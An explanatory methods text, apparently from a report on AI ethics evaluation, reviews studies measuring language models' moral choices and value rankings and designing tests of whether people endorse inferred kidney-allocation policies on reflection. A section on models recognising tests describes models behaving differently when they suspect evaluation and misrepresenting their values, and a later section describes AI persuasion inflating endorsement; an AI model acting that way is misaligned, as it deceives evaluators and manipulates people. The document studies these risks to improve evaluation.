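One of the settings, temperature, controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same reply every time, so a hundred replies are hardly more informative than one.

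Leaving out refusals can distort the results. Suppose a model refuses 30 times out of 100 and picks option A 49 times. It picks A in 70% of its answers, but only 49% of the people who ask will get A. If most refusals come in grave cases, a ranking based on the remaining answers will mainly reflect how the model handles minor cases.

### MoralChoice's estimator

Scherrer and colleagues designed a version of this procedure for the MoralChoice cases. They used three templates. One asks the model to answer A or B, another asks it to repeat the option it would choose, and the third asks whether it would prefer one action to the other, yes or no. With two orders for the actions, this gives six forms of each question. The researchers sampled several replies to each form and used fixed rules to match each reply to an action. They then calculated two quantities:

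> action likelihood = replies to one form that choose the action / all replies to that form
>
> marginal action likelihood = average of the action likelihoods over all six forms

The researcher chooses to give each form equal weight in the average, but someone who knows how users phrase their questions could weight the forms differently.

The average can also hide how much the order of the options affects the model's choice. Suppose the hospitals give a model Maria's case, in which she asks at night whether her cancer has spread. The model chooses to tell her 90% of the time when that option comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. The average of 65% suggests a mild preference for telling her, and it would be the same if the model chose that option 65% of the time in both orders. With 50 replies in each order, the gap of 50 percentage points has a margin of error of about 16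 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

Scherrer and colleagues tell these two models apart using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For two options, entropy is 0 if the model always makes the same choice and 1 if it chooses each option half the time. For the model whose choices change with the order, entropy is 0.47 in the first order and 0.97 in the second, which averages to 0.72. Averaging its choices across both orders first gives 65%, which has an entropy of 0.93. The difference, 0.21, is uncertainty that comes only from changing the order. Subtracting it from 1 gives a consistency score of 0.79. The model that chose the option 65% of the time in both orders would score 1.

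The logistic choice formula can also measure the position effect. Suppose listing an option first adds a fixed amount to its lead over the other option, and listing it second subtracts the same amount. The figures of 90% and 40% then imply that telling Maria leads by 0.9 points on its merits and that position adds or subtracts 1.3 points, which outweighs the model's preference between the two options. Without the position effect, the model would choose to tell her about 71% of the time. But if the hospitals' software always lists that option first, the relevant figure is 90%.

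Scherrer and colleagues applied the method to 28 models available in 2023. Most chose the commonsense action in the clear cases and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Some were uncertain even in clear cases, and the consistency score showed that the form of the question caused this uncertainty in some of these models.

### Changes that should and shouldn't matter

Irrelevant details other than position can also change an answer. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures with no bearing on the moral question, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. Some stories described a picnic, for example, and others a foul smell. The researchers put these stories and pictures in front of existing cases, including those in MoralChoice.

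In the ambiguous cases, the stories changed the probability of choosing a given action by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. Shaw and colleagues calculated these probabilities from the models' internal scores for each answer, so the changes aren't sampling noise. In the clear cases, the small model Llama 3.2 3B was 30 points less likely to choose the right action when given an unpleasant story. Most of this drop wasn't due to the story's mood, because unpleasant stories lowered the probability by at most 9 points more than neutral ones did in any of the models.

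Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made two of them more sensitive to that context. Three of the four models tested with stories were small, and the effects were generally weaker in the fourth, GPT-4.1. Stronger models may therefore be less affected, but the hospitals should still check, because patients will often mention a bad night or an unpleasant smell before asking a question.

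A model can also fail by giving the same answer to two scenarios that call for different ones. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) changed a few words in each of 30 short moral scenarios so that the meaning changed, and asked 374 people and four models to rate how ethical each action was, from −4 to 4. In one scenario, a person cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him", and in the changed version the person does it "to shave him". People's average rating rose from −2.9 to 0.5, while GPT-4o mini's rose only from −3.9 to −3.8. Across all the scenarios, people's ratings moved by an average of 2.2 points and GPT-4o mini's by 0.4.

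GPT-4o mini's ratings had a correlation of 0.99 with people's on the original scenarios, but 0.53 on the reworded ones. A researcher who used only the originals would have concluded that the model judged actions almost exactly as people do. Some of the rewordings were very odd, such as a man who stops his wife from leaving earth or meeting aliens, so puzzlement may explain part of the shift in people's ratings toward the middle. The models are also from 2024 or earlier. The design is still worth copying, because a model that gave every scenario the same rating would pass any test of consistency. The hospitals therefore need some variants that should change the answer and some that shouldn't.

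### Ranking values from conflicts

If a model's choices are reasonably stable, a researcher can combine them into a ranking of its values. Chiu, Wang and colleagues did this in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), using a method called LitmusValues. They drew 16 values, such as truthfulness, care and privacy, from Anthropic's and OpenAI's model specifications. They had a language model expand 1,040 short questions about AI risk into more than 10,000 dilemmas, and used a random sample of 3,000. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that another AI has faked some test results. Reporting this would stop clinical trials that are helping terminally ill patients.

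A model labelled the values behind each action. When the model being tested chooses one action over another, the values behind the chosen action count as beating the values behind the other. LitmusValues turns these wins and losses into Elo ratings. A value's rating rises when it wins, and rises more if the value it beat had a higher rating. A value with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of the time, and one with a 200-point lead is expected to win 76% of the time. This is the logistic choice formula in different units, where one point of score equals about 174 Elo points.

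The leading models of early 2025 all ranked privacy first or second, and creativity, adaptability and learning near the bottom. They differed most visibly on care, which was in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 but tenth for GPT-4.1 and eleventh for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one case, a student's essay contains a hidden plea for help about trouble at home, and the AI is instructed to grade only the essay's technique. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 chose to report the plea, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not.

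These rankings depend on the cases. Elo adjusts for which values each value was compared with, but not for how much was at stake. The same model's rating for truthfulness will be low if every lie in the dataset would save a life, and high if every lie would only spare someone embarrassment. A ranking also leaves out the size of the gaps, so two neighbouring values may be almost tied. To predict what a model will do in Maria's case, the hospitals need its choices in similar cases more than its overall ranking of honesty.

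The stress tests of model specifications described earlier use full written answers instead of choices between two options. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* started from a list of 3,307 values and sampled 150,000 pairs. For each pair, language models wrote a request that made the two values conflict, and versions in which the user clearly favoured one side. This produced over 410,000 scenarios, and the researchers identified about 300,000 of them as sufficiently different from one another. The models refused to write some scenarios on sensitive topics, so such scenarios may be underrepresented.

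Twelve models answered each request. Claude 4 Opus, itself one of the twelve, described seven possible ways to respond, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and matched each answer to one of them. Disagreement is the standard deviation of the twelve scores, for whichever of the two values gives the larger result. If six models score 1 and six score 5, the standard deviation is 2, above the threshold of 1.5 for high disagreement. If eleven models score 3 and one scores 6, it is 0.8, which is below the threshold.

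The models disagreed widely on more than 70,000 scenarios. Their priorities often differed by developer: Claude models favoured ethical responsibility, Gemini models favoured emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. All five OpenAI models broke the company's specification in 9.7% of the scenarios on which they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those on which they disagreed least. But three models judged whether the answers complied, and they agreed only about 70% of the time, partly because they interpreted the specification differently, so some of the apparent violations may be the judges' errors.

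### Models and people on the same kidney cases

A researcher can find out whether a model's priorities are unusual by comparing its choices with people's choices in the same cases. The kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues used eight imaginary patients. Each was 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or frequently, and was healthy or in remission from skin cancer. In an earlier study, 289 people had compared all 28 pairs of these patients. Dickerson and colleagues gave the same pairs to each model 30 times.

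People and models agreed on which two patients should come first and which two last. But people usually put age ahead of drinking, while many of the models did the reverse. Some models followed one feature regardless of the others. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. A priority rule describes such models better than a set of feature weights. People were more flexible, and might choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer.

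The models' answers matched people's in cases where over 90% of people agreed. In cases that divided people, most of the models often favoured the patient most people did not choose. They gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain and the hours the patient could work afterwards, and less to waiting time and obesity. These differences would not have shown up in a test with only easy cases.

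The models also hardly ever chose to toss a coin. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so most often, but still much less than people did. When Dickerson and colleagues replaced the coin toss with other options, such as "I need more information", the models rarely chose those either. Training four open models on people's answers made them toss a coin more often, but over 60% of their tosses came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had asked for a toss.

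The coin tosses are better evidence than the models' lack of variation that people and models differ in decisiveness. The 17% of people's answers that go against the majority are largely due to people disagreeing with one another, and someone with firm views would answer as consistently as a model does. The lack of variation still matters in practice, because a single model advising every hospital would resolve a disputed case the same way everywhere, whereas doctors would differ.

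It is less clear that models should toss more coins. Hadi Hosseini, who led the work that Dickerson and colleagues presented in June 2026, suggested that people may be indecisive because they don't want to accept agency. If so, copying their indecision would not necessarily improve a model's decisions.

### Do answers predict conduct?

All these methods measure what a model writes in reply to a described situation. The hospitals care about what it will do in a real one, and several studies have found that the two can differ.

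Nair and Wang gave the DailyDilemmas cases to small models from five families in two formats. In the short format, a model chose an action. In the long format, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those for its most important values. The rankings of values from the two formats were only weakly correlated. Noise may be part of the reason, because the rankings also varied between repeated long answers, especially for one of the models, and such variation limits how strong the correlation can be. Training the models to follow instructions and human preferences made the two formats agree somewhat better.

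Asking a model directly about its values seems even less informative. Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,200 questions about which of two values mattered more. Privacy ranked 14th out of 16 in both models' answers but first in the dilemmas. The correlations between the stated rankings and those from the dilemmas were −0.12 and −0.32. With only 16 values, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, so the stated rankings were uninformative, but this doesn't show that the models do the opposite of what they say.

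*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) also compared stated values with chosen actions. The best model, GPT-4o mini, had an alignment rate of 0.65, while most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's rates were below 0.25. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested written advice instead of chosen actions. For each of 4,941 situations, GPT-4o listed which of ten values its advice should encourage or discourage, then wrote the advice. Another model labeled which values the advice supported. GPT-4o scored 0.45 for agreement between the two, where 1 is perfect and random labels score about 0.3. The score fell to 0.42 when GPT-4o reasoned in steps before writing. Among four models compared on 500 situations, reasoning lowered the score for three and raised it slightly for Gemini 3 Flash.

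A perfect score wasn't realistic in this test because advice that doesn't mention a value counts as neutral about it, and a short reply can't promote every value the model said mattered. The judge also disagreed with human annotators on some labels. But these problems don't explain why reasoning lowered the scores, unless reasoning also made the advice harder to judge.

The gap can be wider for questionnaires designed for people. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz et al., 2025) gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. It compared the scores with how the models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advised people facing moral problems. The models with the least sexist and least racist questionnaire answers tended to show more bias in the letters and recommendations.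 Morality scores were at best weakly related to the advice.

One possible reason is that a blunt statement about women triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not. The answers were also unstable. When Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the options, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers to the sexism questionnaire.

Studies like this also depend on how well they measure behaviour. Jung and colleagues judged the letters partly by counting words that fit gender stereotypes, such as "warm", but a letter can describe someone as warm without being sexist. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) points out that many tests of behaviour use items that nobody has independently validated, or tasks that still resemble questionnaires.

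Some evidence suggests that choices in dilemmas predict other behaviour. Chiu and colleagues compared the value ratings of 28 models with their scores on HarmBench, which tests whether a model can be led into helping with harms such as cybercrime. Models with higher ratings for privacy tended to be safer (correlation 0.51), and those with higher ratings for care tended to be less safe (−0.48). Six of the 16 values had statistically significant correlations, compared with about one expected by chance. But many of the models came from the same few families, so they provide less evidence than 28 unrelated models would.

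### When to score the reasoning

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 evaluations of moral competence in language models. All but one scored the model's verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer, but only 33 asked the model to justify them. The paper argues that because reasonable people can disagree about moral questions, researchers shouldn't rely so much on whether a model's verdicts match a reference answer.

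Scoring the reasoning is most useful when more than one verdict is defensible. In Maria's case, an assistant could defend either telling her or waiting. But Maria has said she will take a refusal to answer as a yes, so an assistant that recommends waiting without considering this has missed a decisive fact. A model's reasoning can also help predict its choices in new cases. If one model tells Maria because she asked and another because the scan is conclusive, they agree here but may disagree about a patient who hasn't asked.

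The reasoning may also reveal an irrelevant influence that the verdict alone would not show. In one of Shaw and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 4B reasoned that a messy roommate from an unrelated story might have put the user in a bad mood, which could affect the decision.

Scoring the verdicts is enough if almost everyone agrees on the answer and the hospitals only want to know how often the model gets it wrong. Scoring the reasoning can mislead if the stated reasons don't affect the answer. Rakshit and colleagues found that GPT-4o often raised values such as power and achievement in its reasoning, then took no position on them in its advice. To check whether a reason affects the answer, the hospitals can change the fact it depends on. If the assistant says it is waiting because Maria's son will be there in the morning, they can remove the son from the case. If it still waits in the same share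 of replies, his presence probably didn't decide the answer.

### When a model recognises a test

A test predicts a model's behaviour only if the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. Suppose a model recognises 90 of 100 cases as tests and is honest in all of them, but is honest in only five of the other ten. It scores 95% for honesty, but 50% would be a better estimate of how often it is honest in conversations that don't look like tests. Some models' responses mention a suspicion that they are being tested, and Chiu and colleagues warn that strong models may misrepresent their values in some contexts.

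A model that mentions suspecting a test may still behave as it otherwise would, and a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. The hospitals can check whether the suspicion affects choices by rewriting some cases to look more like ordinary work, with spelling mistakes, irrelevant records and no neat pair of options. If the choices change although the moral facts are the same, the original test is a poor guide to how the model behaves in real use. If the choices don't change, that is only mildly reassuring, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

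### Signs that the measurement is wrong

One sign is a ranking of values or features that changes with the format. When Dickerson and colleagues put all the kidney comparisons in one conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave drinking priority over age, but both models gave priority to age when each comparison came in a new conversation.

Some variation between rankings is noise, and the split-half check used for weights shows how much. If rankings from two halves of the cases in one format correlate at 0.9, but rankings from two formats correlate at only 0.4, the format is changing the result. The researcher should then report the rankings separately and rely most on the format closest to the model's actual work.

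The other sign is a gap between answers and actions. Suppose the hospitals have a second model play Maria in 100 full conversations with the assistant. The assistant tells her about the scan in 20 of them, says the results aren't back in 5, and offers to send for a nurse in 75. The two-option question suggested that it would tell her in about 71% of conversations, but that question didn't include offering to send for a nurse, which is what the assistant usually does. The hospitals should also check the ward's message log, because an assistant that offers to send for a nurse may not do it.

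## Testing whether individuals endorse the policy on reflection

People might reject a policy that closely matches their answers if they saw what it does. To test this, a researcher has to show them the choices the policy makes in particular cases, give them reasons to doubt those choices, and ask again. The method is the same whether the policy came from people's choices or from a model's. The researcher first has to decide what counts as reflection, because someone who glances at a choice may judge it differently from someone who thinks about it for an evening.

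### Two standards of reflection

One standard is wide reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their judgements and principles to each other in light of rival principles, arguments and background theories. The philosopher Norman Daniels added a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the independence constraint. Under this constraint, a background theory supports a principle only if the theory rests on something other than the judgements that already support the principle. For example, someone might favour parents in kidney cases and conclude that dependants should count. If they defend this principle with a theory that society owes parents more, but believe the theory only because they favour parents, it gives the principle no support beyond their original judgement.

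The other standard is what a better-informed version of the person would advise. For Richard Brandt, a rational desire is one that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton, quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), imagines a person, A, who gains complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings and makes no errors in choosing means to his ends. This improved self, A+, then says what he would want the ordinary A to want in A's actual circumstances. What A+ wants for himself could be a poor guide for A. For example, A+ doesn't need a second medical opinion because he already knows the diagnosis, but A may badly need one.

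Michael Smith used a similar adviser in *The Moral Problem* to explain what people have reason to do. He added that everyone whose desires were immune to reasoned criticism would have to converge on the same desires. Thirty years later, in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) wrote that the earlier book's route to this theory leads to a dead end, although he still defends a theory of the same general kind.

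Railton's account is about what is good for a person, so it needs some adapting before it applies to judgements about who should get a kidney. Nobody can meet either standard in full, since no one knows all the facts or has considered every principle. But each standard suggests conditions that a test can meet in part:

| Condition | Main source | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| Time and calm | Rawls | Sets no time limit and leaves out people who stand to gain or lose |
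| Relevant facts | Brandt, Railton | Gives a briefing that includes patients' accounts of dialysis |
| Counterarguments | Wide equilibrium | Presents the best case for and against disputed verdicts |
| Independent support | Daniels | Asks for reasons that don't rest on the respondent's earlier choices |
| Sight of the consequences | Both standards | Shows verdicts on new cases, including unwelcome ones |
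| Realistic circumstances | Railton | Asks what a hospital should do with the information it really has |

The last condition is easy to overlook. If the briefing reveals that a patient who was expected to gain 20 years of life died after two, respondents may condemn the verdict that she should get the kidney. The hospital had only the estimate, so the researcher should ask whether the hospital was right to rely on it.

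Rawls also suggested setting aside judgements that people make hesitantly. The Stanford entry describes the objection that someone with far-right commitments may be only weakly drawn to equality, so discarding hesitant judgements would remove the ones that might correct the rest. A researcher can avoid this by asking people how confident they are and keeping all the answers.

### Three objections

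Reflection may make a person's prejudices more coherent without correcting them. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, traces this objection to Brandt and R. M. Hare, who thought reflective equilibrium gives initial intuitions too much credit. The usual reply is that wide reflective equilibrium also considers evidence from fields such as psychology, which can undermine even a strong intuition.

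The reply works only if the test supplies that evidence. If a respondent thinks heavy drinkers deserve less care and the researcher asks only for consistency, the respondent may extend the penalty to drinkers they had spared. Information about the causes of alcohol dependence gives them a reason to reconsider. Even then, some people will keep an ugly view that fits everything else they believe. The test would correctly record that they endorse it, but their endorsement doesn't make the view right.

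Another objection is that people may reach different conclusions on reflection. Duettmann (2023), in *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium*, accepts that there may be as many equilibria as individuals. Brophy replies that we can compare equilibria as scientists compare theories, by how much they explain, how well they fit the evidence and how simple they are. These criteria may help a philosopher choose between theories, but they give a patient who is denied a kidney little reason to be satisfied with the policy.

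The more serious problem for testing individuals is that the same person might reach different conclusions by different routes of reflection. If so, there is no single policy they would endorse on reflection. Because one person can't take both routes from a fresh start, a researcher can instead randomly assign similar people to different routes and compare their conclusions.

The order in which people see cases and arguments is one such difference in route. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. They then tried to remove the effect in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, for which they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

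Every participant judged two versions of the trolley problem. In one, someone saves five people by diverting a runaway boxcar toward one person. In the other, someone saves the five either by pushing a man into the boxcar's path or by dropping him there through a trapdoor. Diverting and pushing were rated as morally equivalent by 24% when diverting came first and 45% when pushing came first. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated their two cases as equivalent was 26% when diverting came first and 56% when pushing or dropping did.

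Wording also affected philosophers' choices. In cases about a deadly disease or a nuclear accident, 79% chose the riskier of two rescue plans when the options were described by how many people would die, compared with 32% when equivalent options were described by how many would be saved.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. The typical time spent on the first boxcar case doubled, from 49 to 98 seconds. These participants were less likely to rate the two cases as equivalent (39% compared with 54%), but the arbitrary order of presentation affected their answers just as much.

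A defender of reflection can reply that people may learn something from the first case and reasonably apply it to the second. If so, people who have seen both cases and can revise their earlier answers should reach the same judgements whatever the order. In the 2012 study, after seeing all the cases, 62% of philosophers endorsed a general principle when the cases came in one order, compared with 46% in the other. The later study did not reproduce this effect, but Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later studies have confirmed the effect of order on judgements about cases.

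The reflection in the experiment was also limited. Participants received no new facts or arguments, and nobody showed them that their answers conflicted. The study is strong evidence that telling people to stop and think is not enough, but it leaves open whether fuller reflection would do better. A researcher should therefore randomise the order of cases and arguments, let people revise all their answers at the end, and compare the groups that saw different orders. With 50 people in each group, chance could produce a gap of up to about 20 percentage points, so a test for order effects needs a fairly large sample.

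### The test step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people endorse the kidney policies inferred from their own answers. The test could go as follows:

1. **Collect first judgements.** Each respondent answers enough cases to infer a policy and says how confident they are in each answer.
2. **Show verdicts on new cases.** Some of the cases are ordinary. Others are likely to be unwelcome, such as a case in which the policy disadvantages people like the respondent or takes a preference to an extreme. The respondent accepts or rejects each verdict.
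3. **Give the facts and the best case on each side.** Everyone gets the same material, in random order.
4. **Let people revise.** They can change their mind about a verdict or change the policy, and they see how any change to the policy would affect their earlier cases.
5. **Ask about all the verdicts again.**
6. **Retest several weeks later.** The respondent judges the same verdicts, along with some new ones, without seeing the arguments again.

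A randomly chosen comparison group judges the same verdicts on the same schedule. Its members read an unrelated text of similar length instead of the arguments, and they don't get the chance to revise. Their answers show how much judgments change without the researcher's help, though members may still think about the cases on their own.

Ruth's answers, for example, fit the earlier policy in which each dependant counts as much as six years of life. She gave the kidney to a patient with two dependants and 10 years to gain (a score of 22) over a patient with no dependants and 20 years to gain (a score of 20). The researcher now shows her a case in which the policy chooses a patient with three dependants and 5 years to gain (a score of 23) over another patient with no dependants and 20 years to gain. Ruth rejects this choice because the other patient would have gained four times as many years.

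She could accept the verdict, or she could change the policy so that it counts at most two dependants. The parent of three would then score 17 and lose, while the parent of two would still win with 22. This change fits both her answers, but she needs a reason for stopping at two. A third child loses as much as the first when a parent dies, so the limit seems to have no basis except her two choices.

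Ruth might decide that what matters is whether a family keeps its carer. This would give her a reason, independent of the two cases, to add six years for having dependants, however many there are. The parent of three would then score 11 and lose, but the parent of two would score 16 and also lose, so Ruth would have to give up her first answer. The researcher shouldn't push her either way, but should test whichever policy she settles on with new cases, because she has just adjusted it to fit these two.

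### When 38 changes look like two

The figures in this example are invented. Twenty respondents each judge ten verdicts, which makes 200. They accept 168 at first, or 84%. After reflection, they withdraw 18 of these acceptances and reverse 20 of their rejections:

| | Accepted after reflection | Rejected after reflection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted at first | 150 | 18 | 168 |
| Rejected at first | 20 | 12 | 32 |
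| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

Respondents changed their minds about 38 verdicts, or 19%, after reflection, although total endorsement rose only from 84% to 85%. The researcher should therefore publish the whole table, because the totals alone make it look as if reflection made no difference. The table also shows that people accepted 75% of the verdicts both before and after reflection, which is a more cautious measure of support than 85%.

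The comparison group shows how much of this change to attribute to reflection. Suppose its members also accept 168 of 200 verdicts at first, then withdraw 9 acceptances and reverse 7 rejections. They have changed 8% of their answers, compared with 19% in the reflection group. The difference of 11 percentage points has a margin of error of about 7 points if the answers are independent, or about 9 points if changes by the same person have a correlation of 0.1. Both margins are smaller than the difference, so reflection has probably changed some people's minds.

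The reflection group reversed 20 of its 32 rejections, compared with 7 of 32 in the comparison group, and chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The reflection group also withdrew 18 of its 168 acceptances, compared with 9 of 168, but chance could explain that difference. This is good evidence that reflection led people to accept verdicts they had first rejected, but only weak evidence that it led them to reject verdicts they had first accepted.

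The researcher should then look at which verdicts changed. Suppose 15 of the 20 reversals involved a kidney for a heavy drinker. The policy ignores drinking, and respondents came to agree with that. Suppose 12 of the 18 withdrawals involved a winner with three or more dependants, compared with only one of the nine withdrawals in the comparison group. This suggests that the policy gives large families too much weight, which the researcher can check with new cases of that kind.

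Acceptance also needs a baseline, because some people will accept almost anything they are shown. The researcher can get one by mixing in verdicts that are the opposite of what the policy would choose. If respondents accept 84% of the real verdicts, that is very weak evidence that they endorse the policy if they also accept 80% of the opposite ones, but much stronger evidence if they accept only 30%.

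### How much answers change anyway

The comparison group's 8% is plausible for a mixture of easy and hard cases, but the rate could be much higher for hard cases alone. Boerstler and colleagues found that people departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time on controversial kidney cases. Someone who does this at random 10% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), because either answer could be the unusual one. Someone who does it 18% of the time will give different answers about 30% of the time. If all 200 verdicts were on cases that hard, wavering alone could explain all 38 changes.

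On uncontroversial cases, by contrast, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. Only five of the 52 people in the larger of Boerstler and colleagues' two studies were consistent on all six repeated cases. Few of the inconsistencies seem to have been accidental, since respondents in that study had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They were least consistent when their other answers implied that the two patients had similar claims.

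Boerstler and colleagues also fitted separate models to each person's answers on different days and compared the models' predictions across all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person made the same prediction about 80% of the time on average, only a little more often than models of two different people, which did so about 73% of the time. Even for an imaginary respondent who always followed the same rule, the models' predictions matched only 89% of the time, because each model had only one session's answers to learn from.

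The kidney studies give no support for treating a slow answer as a considered one. In one controversial case, answers that went against a person's usual choice took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for the others. Close calls probably cause both the delay and the wavering, so this doesn't mean that thinking longer makes people less reliable, but researchers can't use response time to identify reflection.

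Changes over several sessions are harder to interpret. Many of the steadier participants in *Moral Change or Noise?* came to rely on fewer features. If they were tired, a policy should follow their earlier answers, but if they were working out what mattered to them, it should follow the later ones. The comparison group can help because tiredness should affect both groups, while the arguments affect only one.

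Another 153 of the 404 participants were below the median for the stability of both their answers and the models fitted to them. They kept changing how much weight they gave each feature, and models fitted to a single session usually predicted their later answers less accurately. For people like these, a policy inferred in the first session may be out of date by the final test, and they might reject its verdicts for that reason. The researcher can check by asking for some new choices in the last session and refitting the policy. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why someone's preferences changed, so the researcher should also ask for a reason whenever someone revises a verdict.

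### Matching an answer and accepting a policy

Researchers have used several simpler tests of whether people agree with a machine's ethics. Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth, which infers rules from ethicists' answers to cases, with what they called an Ethical Turing Test. They compared the machine's answers to 28 multiple-choice questions in four domains with those of five ethicists. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the machine's.

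This result is less impressive than it seems, because about 60% of the questions came from the cases used to train the system and one of the five was the project's own ethicist. If that person agreed with the machine every time, the other four agreed 85% of the time. The total also doesn't show how many of the 17 disagreements were on new cases. If all of them were, agreement on new cases was only about 70%.

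The test also measured how often the ethicists' answers to cases matched the machine's, which is different from reflective endorsement. An ethicist could match every answer and still object to the rule after reading it, or disagree on a case and then be persuaded by the reasons for the rule. The 17 disagreements would have been a good place to start testing for reflective endorsement, by showing each ethicist the machine's answer and the arguments for and against it.

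WeBuildAI, a 2019 project by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, came closer by having people judge models of their own views. A charity had to decide which organisations should receive donated food. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff helped to build the models, partly by choosing between pairs of possible recipients. They then examined the models, which later voted on their behalf.

This gives people a chance to notice when a model describes them wrongly. But someone can agree that a model describes them accurately and still not want it to make decisions. A volunteer might recognise that she favours nearby organisations because the drive is shorter, but think that the charity shouldn't favour them for that reason. Researchers should therefore ask people both whether the model is accurate and whether they want it to make decisions. If someone says that it is accurate but shouldn't decide,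 its accuracy is not a reason to use it.

### Who people think is speaking

People's opinion of a verdict may also depend on where they think it came from. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), Garcia, Qian and Palminteri asked participants to read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, guess whether a human or a language model had written each one, and say whether they agreed with it. Participants guessed correctly more often than chance, but less than 75% of the time.

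Participants agreed less with justifications they believed an AI had written, whoever the actual author was. Yet they did not prefer human-written justifications overall, and in particularly hard moral scenarios they preferred the AI-written ones. Length, typing errors, the use of "I" and mentions of costs and benefits influenced their guesses about authorship or their agreement.

Suspecting that an AI wrote the justification may have made people disagree with it. But the participants formed their own beliefs about the source, so some may have guessed "AI" because they already disliked the justification. Garcia and colleagues suggest something similar when they write of "motivated belief". To separate these explanations, a researcher could tell one randomly assigned group that a person wrote a text and another that an AI wrote the same text, and tell everyone the truth afterwards.

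Other studies have also found that people like AI's moral reasoning when they don't know its source. In a study by Aharoni (2024), a representative sample of 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above people's on almost every dimension. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* describes an experiment in which participants preferred ChatGPT's advice 59.6% of the time over that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Appiah attributed this to the model's persuasiveness and its ability to find a "cultural average".

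If Appiah is right, people prefer the advice partly for how it sounds. If a language model explains one policy and a nurse explains its rival, the researcher may end up comparing their prose. Even with the names removed, people still guess the source from the style. One editor should rewrite all the explanations to a similar length and tone, and respondents should say at the end who they think wrote each one, so that the researcher can check whether their guesses correlate with their answers.

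When the source is hidden, people's answers show whether they agree with the policy's verdicts, but not whether they accept a machine that follows it. Someone may think a verdict is right and still want a doctor to make the decision, perhaps because a doctor can be held to account. Researchers should treat that as a reason, not a bias. After the blind stage, they can reveal that the hospital plans to have software apply the policy, then ask again and record the two answers separately.

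### How persuasion can manufacture endorsement

A test of reflection gives people arguments because good arguments should sometimes change their minds. But a skilful argument can also move people towards a policy they would not have accepted after hearing an equally skilful reply. AI makes this problem worse. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. An AI that explains its own policy to respondents could therefore produce high endorsement whatever the policy's merits.

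An experiment can reveal this. Take a set of kidney cases in which one policy favours parents and a rival policy favours whoever would gain more years. The researcher randomly divides respondents into three groups, gives each the same facts, and has the same AI system argue in different ways. The results might look like this:

| What the AI argues | Respondents who accept the policy favouring parents (invented figures) |
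|---|---|
| Only for the policy | 75% |
| Only for its rival | 40% |
| Equally for both | 58% |

A developer who ran only the first version could announce that three quarters of people endorse its policy on reflection. The other groups show that acceptance can change by 35 points depending on which side the AI takes. The 58% is a better estimate, but a system meant to be even-handed may still argue one side better. The researcher should therefore ask people who hold each view to check that the system has argued it well.

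The arguments should be fixed texts that everyone reads. A chatbot can find out what each respondent cares about, adapt to it and keep arguing until they give in, so respondents wouldn't all take the same test. The system whose policy is being tested also shouldn't write the only defence of it. Brandt's standard calls for vivid information, but a moving account of one patient's life on dialysis gives that patient an advantage, so respondents should read such an account for both patients or for neither.

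A delayed retest checks whether acceptance outlasts the conversation. In the earlier example, people came to accept 20 verdicts they had first rejected. If they still accept 17 of them a month later, the change of mind has mostly lasted. If they accept only 6, the arguments may have had a passing effect, and the 85% endorsement rate is too high. The comparison group needs the same retest, since some people will go back to their old answers through ordinary wavering.

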